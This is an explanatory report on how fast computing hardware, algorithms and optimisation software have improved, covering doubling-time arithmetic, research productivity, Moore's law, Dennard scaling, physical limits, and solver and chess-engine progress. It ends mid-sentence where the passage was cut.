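# Rates of Progress in Computing, Biotechnology and AI, and What They Say About Difficulty

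## What is a rate of progress, and what makes a problem hard?

A rate of progress is the speed at which a measured feature of a technology improves, such as the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that fit on a computer chip, the cost of reading a person's DNA, or the number of new medicines a drug company produces per dollar of research spending. Economists and engineers have tracked such measures for decades, and the rates differ enormously.

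The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a trend called Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. DNA sequencing improved much faster for a time. In figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the cost of sequencing a human genome halved every few months during 2008, after laboratories switched to a new kind of machine. In drug discovery, by contrast, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

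A field can move fast because its problems are easy, or because many people work on it with a lot of money and computing power. The main dispute about these speeds is which explanation is right, for example whether sequencing has moved faster than drug development because it is easier. The dispute is hard to follow without being clear about what "rate" and "hard" mean.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

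A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time. If it doubles every two years, its doubling time is two years, and it will be 32 times as large after ten years and about 33 million times as large after fifty. For a falling cost, the equivalent measure is the halving time, and the arithmetic is the same.

The growth rate expresses the same speed as a percentage. If a quantity starts at q₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years it has reached

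q(t) = q₀ × e^(gt)

where e is the constant 2.718. The quantity has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which happens when gt equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. So the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, and the growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time. For a two-year doubling time that gives 0.693 / 2, or about 35% a year.

A continuous growth rate of 35% a year produces a doubling in two years, even though 1.35 × 1.35 is only 1.82. A continuous rate assumes that growth compounds at every instant, so January's gain is itself growing by February. Over a full year, 35% continuous growth is the same as a gain of 41%, and two years of 41% make a doubling. Treating the 35% as a yearly compounded gain would make a fifty-year projection too low by a factor of ten. From here on, "growth rate" means the continuous figure.

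Continuous rates are convenient because they add up. If the number of transistors on a chip grows at 35% a year while the price of the chip falls at 10%, transistors per dollar grow at 45%. Continuous rates are also symmetric for rises and falls. A doubling over two years is +35% a year and a halving over the next two is −35%, while the compounded rates would be +41% and −29%.

The growth rate between two measurements is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by the years between them. A hundredfold fall over sixty years is a rate of 7.7% a year, or a halving every nine years. The calculation uses only the two endpoints, so the choice of dates can matter a lot. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the price of a genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022, so it halved every 14 months or so on average. In 2008 it was falling much faster than that.

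Researchers usually plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same factor (10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a bend means the rate has changed. On an ordinary axis, the transistor counts would be almost unreadable because the first forty of the fifty years would lie in the bottom 3% of the chart.

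But many people misread logarithmic charts. In the experiment reported in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, people who saw deaths on a logarithmic scale understood and predicted the course of the pandemic less accurately than people who saw the same deaths on an ordinary scale. A straight line on a logarithmic chart looks like steady, modest progress, even when half of all the growth came in the last doubling.

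### Progress as productivity times effort

A growth rate measures results and leaves out what they cost. To bring in the cost, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the rate into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the amount of research that goes in. It is usually measured by dividing spending on research and development by the going wage for a highly educated worker, which gives an "effective number of researchers". A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half of the money went on equipment. Wages rise as an economy grows, so if spending were not divided by the wage, research would seem to get less productive every year simply because researchers were better paid. The method also roughly adjusts for talent, since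 a less able researcher generally earns less and so counts for less.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. Suppose that two fields both double every two years, and that one has 1,000 effective researchers while the other has 10,000. Their growth rates are the same, but each researcher in the smaller field contributes 0.035 percentage points of annual growth, ten times as much as each researcher in the larger one.

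The growth rate can also mislead in the other direction. A third field with 100 researchers and a growth rate of 3.5% would take twenty years to double. It would look stagnant next to the others, even though its researchers are as productive as those in the field of 1,000. Its growth may be slow only because it has few researchers.

Hiring 900 more people would bring the field up to speed only if productivity held steady. It might not, because a field that expands quickly may hire less able people or set several teams to work on the same thing. Bloom and colleagues assume in their main results that doubling the effort doubles the progress, but they also try a version in which doubling the effort yields only about 68% more progress.

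A bigger caution is that a fall in research productivity is evidence that problems have become harder, but it can have other causes. Research productivity isn't observed directly. It is calculated by dividing growth by research effort, so it also reflects any influence on growth that the effort figure misses. A discovery in materials science that helps chip designers will raise the measured productivity of chip research, although the chip designers did nothing new. A company that moves its researchers onto defending its market position will lower it. In medicine, Scannell argues, cheap and effective old drugs make it less worthwhile to develop new ones for the same illness, so the return on research can fall even where good ideas are as easy to find as ever.

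The result also depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count proportional gains, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why this should be the benchmark. The question is fair because the choice of measure can reverse the answer. By the proportional measure, chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, since research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same. If we instead count the transistors added per researcher, the same figures imply that productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. The proportional measure is still more useful for comparing fields, since transistors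 and genomes have no common unit, but it doesn't show whether a doubling in one field is worth as much as a doubling in another.

### Four meanings of "hard"

People who call a problem hard can mean at least four different things.

The difficulty of a problem may mean the total effort needed to solve it, measured in researcher-years (one person working for one year). This is the natural measure for problems that are either solved or unsolved, with nothing in between, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. Nobody knows how large the total is until the work is over.

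A company deciding what to fund next will care more about the effort needed for the next proportional gain, which is the inverse of research productivity. In the field with 1,000 researchers and a two-year doubling time, the next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, compared with 20,000 in the field with 10,000 researchers.

The effort needed for each gain may rise as a field advances, and how quickly it rises is another kind of difficulty. Bloom and colleagues describe it with a number, β (beta). When a technology improves by 1%, the effort needed to improve it by another 1% rises by about β percent. Each doubling takes about 15% more effort than the one before if β is 0.2, and eight times as much if β is 3.

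β is different from the yearly fall in research productivity, which also depends on how fast the field is growing. A field with a β of 0.2 and a growth rate of 35% loses 7% of its productivity a year, while a field with a β of 3 and a growth rate of 1% loses only 3%. Productivity falls faster in the first field because it goes through many more doublings, even though each doubling reduces productivity far less.

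Finally, a problem can be hard because the field is close to a limit that no amount of effort will get past. A power station that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity will never double that figure. How large an improvement near a limit appears depends heavily on the measure. Raising a test score from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but halves the number of errors.

Which of two fields is harder can depend on which of these meanings is used. In a made-up example, field A's first doubling takes 10 researcher-years, and each later one takes twice as many as the one before. Field B's first doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years, and each later one takes 10% more than the one before. Both fields have completed ten doublings.

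| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort so far (researcher-years) | 10,230 | 15,937 |
| Effort for the next doubling (researcher-years) | 10,240 | 2,594 |
| Rise in effort from one doubling to the next | 100% | 10% |
| Doublings left before a physical limit | 20 | 1 |

Field B took more work to get this far and has almost no room left to improve. Field A took less work, but its next doubling will take as much work as all the earlier ones combined. Which field is harder depends on which row is used to compare them.

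### Difficulty in the problem and in the solver

People usually want to know a problem's intrinsic difficulty, the part that comes from the problem itself and not from how few people or resources went into it. We cannot measure it directly. The economist Nelson (2002) offers a theory of where it comes from in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*.

Nelson accepts that money explains part of the unevenness. Drug companies have done little about certain tropical diseases because patients in poor countries promise little profit. But many human wants go unmet even though meeting them would make someone rich, and medicine had by then found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. Nelson suggests that the difference depends largely on how well people can experiment. Fields advance quickly when someone can test a change cheaply, away from where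 it will eventually be used, get a clear answer, and count on the same result elsewhere. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels for this, and chemical engineers had pilot plants. Teachers have nothing comparable, and a method that succeeds in one school often disappoints in the next. Its lasting effects may also take years to appear.

Good experiments can make up for a lack of theory. Sailors could prevent scurvy with lime juice long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is a definite substance and almost anyone can correctly follow an instruction to drink it.

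Nelson calls this explanation tentative, and it rests mostly on comparisons between cases. It also doesn't cleanly separate difficulty from resources, because wind tunnels cost money, and a well-funded field can sometimes buy better experiments.

Difficulty also depends on who is solving the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves three disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have disguised it as stories about monsters who pass globes to each other or change the globes' sizes. Underneath, every version has the same positions, moves and shortest solution. Yet Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

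They attributed the gap to working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. In the harder stories, players had to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with another just to check that a move was legal. This left too little working memory to plan even two moves ahead, so their moves brought them no closer to the goal. Once practice had made the rules familiar, players finished within about a minute, whichever version they had.

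All the versions would be equally easy for a computer program that searched through the positions. The puzzles take only minutes, so the 16-fold gap may not carry over to work as different as chip design or drug discovery. Still, the effort a problem has taken human researchers could be a poor guide to the effort it would take machines, or people with better tools.

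## How fast have chips and computers improved?

Computing is the usual example of a fast-moving technology, and most people know its pace as Moore's law. They use the name loosely, for improvements in the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a computer or the price of a calculation. This made little practical difference for decades because all three improved together, but since the mid-2000s their rates of improvement have differed widely.

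### What Moore counted

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked for the number of components, such as transistors and resistors, that gives a chip the lowest cost per component. A chip with very few components has a high cost per component because the silicon and package cost about the same however few it holds. But adding components makes it more likely that one will be faulty, so the maker has to throw away more chips. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

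Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, counted the components on the most complex chips, a slightly different measure. That number had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, when the count began with a single transistor. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed the components 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of using less of the surface for wiring and insulating gaps and more of it for components. Growth rates add, so cleverness contributed 29 percentage points of the 69% annual growth, and larger chips and finer lines contributed the other 40.

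But the newest memory chips wasted so little space that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Growth of 40% a year would double the count every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Neither paper mentions the often-quoted figure of 18 months, although the economist Nordhaus (2007) attributes it to Moore in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*.

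The two-year forecast did very well. Our World in Data's transistor counts for 1971 and 2021 work out at a doubling every 2.03 years.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

A transistor's gate, an electrode on top of a thin insulating layer, controls whether current can flow through the silicon channel underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, while adding proportionately more of the impurities that make silicon conduct. If the factor is two:

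- The transistor takes up a quarter of the area, so four times as many fit on a chip.
- Half the voltage acts over half the distance, so the electric field stays the same and electrons move just as fast. The current halves.
- The gate needs only a quarter of the charge to switch. With a quarter of the area and half the insulator thickness, it stores half as much charge per volt, and the voltage has halved too.
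- Moving a quarter of the charge with half the current takes half the time, so the transistor switches twice as fast.
- Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses a quarter of the power. It also finishes in half the time, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy.

With four times as many transistors, each using a quarter of the power and switching twice as fast, the chip gives off the same heat as before and does eight times as much switching per second. Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, manufacturers who learned to print finer lines improved density, speed and energy efficiency at the same time.

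Dennard and colleagues confirmed the main relationships by building transistors at two scales, a factor of five apart. They also noted some exceptions. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals don't travel along them any faster. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. How steeply it rises depends on temperature, which doesn't shrink with the transistor.

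In 1974 leakage was mostly a concern for memory chips. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that by 2005 it had become a problem for the whole industry. By their figures, lowering a transistor's threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts multiplies its leakage by 100. Once the threshold could fall no further, lowering the supply voltage to save energy would make the transistor slower. Voltages almost stopped falling with the 130-nanometre generation of chips in the early 2000s.

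Designers had also been pushing chips closer to their heat limit. They had roughly doubled clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for only part of this increase, and designers also divided the work into shorter steps. Power per unit of chip area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s. Once voltages stopped falling, more and faster transistors would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but used the extra ones for additional processor cores, which help only when a program can divide its work among them.

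### How the rates came apart

The slowdown is clearest in clock speed. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine ran at 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, after which growth stalled.

The energy efficiency of computers has kept improving, but more slowly since 2000. Koomey (2010) compared computers built between 1946 and 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years, a trend now called Koomey's law. The trend is older than the chip, and the efficiency of vacuum-tube machines doubled even faster, every 1.35 years. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* puts the doubling time after 2000 at 2.6 years. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) puts it at 2.3 years for the most efficient supercomputers from 2008 to 2023. These figures are for machines running at full output.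 Many computers are idle most of the time, and Koomey found that efficiency in typical use improved faster between 2008 and 2016.

Nordhaus estimated the cost of computation back to 1850, when clerks did sums by hand. He spread each machine's price over its working life, added running costs, and compared speeds through a chain of linked tests, from simple addition to modern software. After inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline coming after the Second World War. It was already falling at 45% a year between 1945 and 1955, before anyone had made an integrated circuit.

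*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 using chip prices and standard performance tests. It covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and GPUs, graphics processors that do many simple calculations at once and are now widely used for AI. The published rates use base-10 logarithms, so multiplying them by 2.3 gives continuous growth rates.

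The research organisation Epoch AI measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the combined performance of all those sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. Adjusted for inflation, price-performance rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of 40%. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Three years is a short record, and price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

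| What improved | Period | Years to double (for a cost, to halve) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2021 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1980s to 2000–2006 | 2.4 |
| Clock speed | since about 2006 | almost no growth |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1946–2009 | 1.6 |
| Computations per unit of energy | after 2000 | 2.6 |
| Cost of computation, all machines | 1945–1980 | 1.9 |
| Cost of computation, all machines | 1980–2006 | 1.1 |
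| Cost of computation, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 |
| Cost of computation, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| Cost of computation, CPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 |
| Cost of computation, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| Cost of computation, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

The 21-year figure for CPUs probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four tests, and in one of them, which times single tasks heavy in decimal arithmetic, the cost rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up prices. In the two tests that measure total throughput, which includes the work done by extra cores, costs halved every six or seven years, still far more slowly than before 2005.

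### What supplies the gains in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still getting smaller, but new manufacturing generations arrive less often than the old two-year rhythm. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre in late 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025. (These names are labels and no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.)

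The trend in cost per transistor is less clear. In 1975 Moore reported that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold since the first chips, which implies a halving about every 14 months. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", so the cost of each transistor should halve in that time. Chipmakers rarely publish their cost per transistor, and estimates for chip generations since about 2012 differ on whether it has kept falling.

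The performance of AI chips has risen faster than their price. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Smaller transistors explain only part of that gain. Chipmaking machines can print an area of only about 8 square centimetres at a time, so manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory in one package. In 2025, packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than the supply of processor silicon did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

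Specialised circuits also make chips faster for AI. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and Google's TPUs and the "tensor cores" in Nvidia's GPUs have circuits built for this. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* measured chips on ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and found that tensor cores and number formats designed for AI added gains beyond the rate in the title.

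Those formats store each number in fewer bits. AI models can often work with the lower precision, and shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory. On Nvidia's GB200, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the number of operations per second, and going from 8 to 4 doubles it again. Epoch's price-performance measure multiplies operations by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the operations leaves it unchanged. Developers who can use shorter numbers have therefore gained more than 49% a year. But like the cleverness Moore described in 1975, this source of progress will run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reduce each number to a single bit.

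### Has Moore's law ended?

AI chip prices have risen so much that it is hard to say Moore's law still holds for these chips by Intel's definition. People who say the law has ended can also point to the failure of Dennard scaling and the slower fall in CPU costs. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the exponential trend in energy efficiency may not last much longer either. The paper argues for a different kind of hardware, but its warning fits the slowdown that Koomey found after 2000.

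People who think Moore's law continues reply that engineers have passed supposed limits before. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes how the industry got past barriers that looked fundamental in 2005. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by the chip technology company Rambus, accepted that Dennard's simple rules were no longer enough, but listed replacements such as stretched silicon crystals, better insulators and transistors with more than one gate. Transistor counts can also keep rising if chips get bigger. In 2024 a company unveiled a chip with 4 trillion transistors, according to Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'*. The chip has room for that many because it takes up most of a silicon wafer.

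The disagreement is partly about which computing to count. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into a single cost index and tried different guesses about how much people used each, keeping the chips and prices the same. After 2015, the cost of computation was halving every 16 years if GPUs made up 5% of use by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they made up 50%. Fast progress ended around 2005 for programs that run one step after another on a single core, but performance per dollar for training AI models has recently improved about as fast as it did in the early decades of computing.

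### How close are chips to physical limits?

The firmest limit comes from thermodynamics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, can do up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, according to Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, perhaps thousands, so the real gap is smaller but still very large. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in theory use less energy.

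Today's type of transistor, known as CMOS, will reach its limit much sooner. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts its minimum energy use at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. The H100 uses about seven times that much. At Rahman's rate of improvement, a doubling of efficiency every two years, chips would reach the minimum within six years of the H100's release. The limit exists largely because leakage keeps voltages from falling much further, and every switch still has to charge a gate and its wires.

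But 100 femtojoules is a rough figure, and it depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's GB300 can do 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at a rated power of about 1,400 watts, or 93 femtojoules per operation. This is already below the supposed floor because multiplying 4-bit numbers takes much less work than multiplying 16-bit ones.

Estimates of the smallest possible transistor have also depended on assumptions about its design. In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gave a minimum channel length of about 100 nanometres for a standard transistor. The calculation assumed an insulating layer 3 nanometres thick and impurities spread evenly through the channel. Engineers changed the design, and chips had dimensions below 100 nanometres by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*.

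The size of atoms leaves manufacturers less room to keep shrinking transistors. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres, and the gates in leading chips are roughly 15 nanometres long, or fewer than 30 repeats. Halving that length three more times would leave fewer than four repeats. After that, manufacturers could fit more transistors into the same area only by stacking them in layers.

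## How fast has software improved on the same hardware?

A computer can get more done because its chips are faster or because its programs need fewer steps. People tend to get new machines and new programs together, which makes the two kinds of progress easy to confuse. To separate them, researchers measure software progress by timing an old program and a new one on the same machine, and hardware progress by timing one unchanged program on an old machine and a new one.

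### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new SAT solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. A SAT solver takes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables and tries to find values that satisfy all of them or prove that none exist. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs, for example. The study ran three solvers from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

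Fichte and colleagues also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The table shows how many problems at least one of the three solvers finished.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of hardware progress alone raised the number of problems solved by 37, as did twenty years of software progress alone. Together they raised it by 111, which is 37 more than the sum of the separate gains. There is no obvious way to credit those extra 37 problems to either hardware or software.

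The measured progress also depends on the machine. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver. On the old computer it solved 77, while the other two modern solvers solved 98 and 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware partly explains this. Testing on an old machine can therefore understate software progress, while testing on a new one puts old programs at a disadvantage because they weren't written for that hardware.

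Faster hardware may also help researchers find better software. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms (step-by-step methods of calculation), but that most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough. If so, some of the progress measured on a fixed machine still depended on faster machines elsewhere.

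Another difficulty is that SAT competitions replace many of their problems each time, so the winners' times from different years aren't directly comparable. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) therefore compares times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. The best time fell by an average of 35% in two years. Progress looks much faster on a set of problems that a SAT researcher had picked to illustrate it. The time for one of them fell from 30 minutes in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, although faster computers may account for some of that.

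### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

Computer scientists can also measure progress without running any code, by working out how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input, n. Doubling the input quadruples the number of steps for an algorithm that takes about n² steps, but only doubles it for one that takes about n. These growth patterns are called complexity classes.

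Suppose we have a list of n positive and negative numbers and want the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum, a problem that comes up in genetics. The obvious method adds up the entries between every possible starting point and end point, which takes about n³ steps. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, soon found a method that takes n² steps, and Michael Shamos found one that takes about n log n. By 1982 Jay Kadane had a method that reads the list only once, taking about n steps. It adds each number to a running total and records the highest total so far. Whenever the total drops below zero, it resets the total to zero, since including a run with a negative sum would only lower the sum of the numbers that follow.

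On a computer that does a billion steps a second, the times would be roughly as follows.

| Numbers in the list | n³ steps | n² steps | n log n steps | n steps | Speed-up from n³ to n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 10 microseconds | 0.7 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 10 thousand |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 microseconds | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 32 years | 17 minutes | 20 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 1 trillion |

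The speed-up is n³ divided by n, or n², so it grows 10,000-fold when the list is 100 times as long. A computer 1,000 times faster would cut every time in the table by the same factor, however long the list, and the n³ method would still need 12 days for a million numbers.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, did this kind of calculation for 113 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for solving the same problem. They chose families described as important in textbooks and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a method whose number of steps grows like n² or n³, where n is the size of the input, replaced one whose number of steps grows exponentially.

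Whether a family had improved faster than hardware depended heavily on the size of the input. The yearly gains below are compounded percentages.

| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These yearly figures are averages over long periods. A typical algorithm family improved only once or twice after its first algorithm, so its progress came in occasional jumps, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly.

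Counting steps this way ignores constants, such as whether a method takes 2n steps or 50n. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the constants for 65% of families, and found that including them made almost no difference. An exception is matrix multiplication, where the constants in the theoretically fastest methods are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working version. Practical software also often improves by giving approximate answers, spreading work over many processors, or running faster on inputs other than the worst possible one, and the survey leaves out these gains.

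Improvements have also become less common. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, a higher share than in later decades. One reason is that many of these problems already have an algorithm in the best possible complexity class. Thompson's talk *Algorithm Improvement* (2022) put the share at nearly two-thirds.

### Solvers for planning problems

Companies have paid for faster optimisation software for decades, so there is a long record of its progress. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when costs and constraints are proportional to the quantities in the plan. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes the problem much harder.

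*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period on one modern computer, using each generation's best time for every problem. Software had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. The same old solver ran about 20 times faster on the modern computer than on a Pentium III. Over twenty years, these gains equal a doubling in speed every 6.3 years for linear programming, 3.5 years for mixed-integer programming and 4.6 years for hardware.

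The factor of 50 covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that the old solvers could finish within a day. In a standard set of 240 problems from 2017, the old solvers could not solve 149 within 24 hours each, even on a modern computer. The new ones typically needed less than two minutes. The speed-up on these problems is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

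Researchers often record such failures as if the old solver had finished exactly at the time limit, which makes the measured speed-up depend heavily on the limit. Using the same solvers and problems, Koch and colleagues found a speed-up of 37 with a limit of one hour per problem and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Counting every failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised it to 8,125. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a similar problem in image recognition, where choosing an easy or a difficult target accuracy could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

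Published figures for mixed-integer programming disagree widely. One comparison that Koch and colleagues cite found that the solver CPLEX became 68 times faster between 1991 and 2007. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes an estimated cumulative speed-up of 780,000 times from software alone between 1991 and 2015. Eight more years can hardly account for the difference. The time limit in the first comparison may help explain it, because the 1991 version of CPLEX solved only 15% of the test problems within the limit, which hid how slow it was on the rest. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* gives a historic speed-up of a trillion times, presumably including faster computers.

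People who measure software progress may also have a stake in the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed and analysed a 21-year record in which software outpaced Moore's law. Koch and colleagues add that developers have tuned their programs to the standard test problems, which makes new solvers look better than they would on unfamiliar problems.

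### Compilers

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the chip, and a good one finds ways to make the program run faster. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed that better compilers double the speed of programs only once every 18 years. He reasoned that compiler optimisations make a typical program about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that researchers had been working on them for about 36 years.

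*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the idea by running standard programs with optimisation switched on and off. On average, optimisation made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times faster and scientific programs heavy in decimal arithmetic 8.1 times faster. Spread over 45 years of compiler research, these gains amount to a doubling of speed every 26 years for the first group and every 15 years for the second.

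The test probably understates progress a little, because a modern compiler produces decent code even with optimisation off. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, instead compared two releases of LLVM, a widely used compiler. Programs compiled with the 2020 release ran 10–20% faster than those compiled with the 2010 release, which implies that speed doubles every 40 to 75 years. The newer release also took about twice as long to compile them. The post calls its test unscientific. The test used only one graphics library, whose code was already carefully optimised, leaving less for a compiler to improve.

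### Chess, Gurobi and nanoGPT up to 2026

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which updates several of these records.

Stockfish is a free chess program that anyone can help to improve. An independent site, Next Chess Move, plays each new development version 20,000 times against a fixed older one, so the gains don't come from faster hardware. Between 2013 and 2026 Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo scale, or around 50 a year. A player with a 100-point lead should take about 64% of the points in a match, and one with a 675-point lead about 98%.

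Grace had also found that the best chess programs gained around 50 Elo a year over four decades, but attributed roughly half of that to faster computers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later estimate that hardware mattered about twice as much as software. Stockfish has therefore gained Elo as quickly from software alone as earlier programs did from software and hardware combined, although Elo points from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

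Steady gains in Elo can correspond to exponential gains in speed. Stockfish's developers say that version 17, from 2024, can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at roughly the same quality. Speed therefore doubled about every 15 months.

Gurobi's solver has improved much more slowly. Its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 made it 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster on the same machine and problems, according to the company's own tests. Together they made it about 1.4 times as fast, a rate that would double its speed every eight years. In 2013 Grace reported that some mixed-integer solvers had been doubling in speed every year. However, Gurobi's progress no longer fully represents the field's. Several Chinese companies have launched solvers since 2019, and some now rank among the top performers in independent tests, according to *An overview of mathematical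 programming solvers*.

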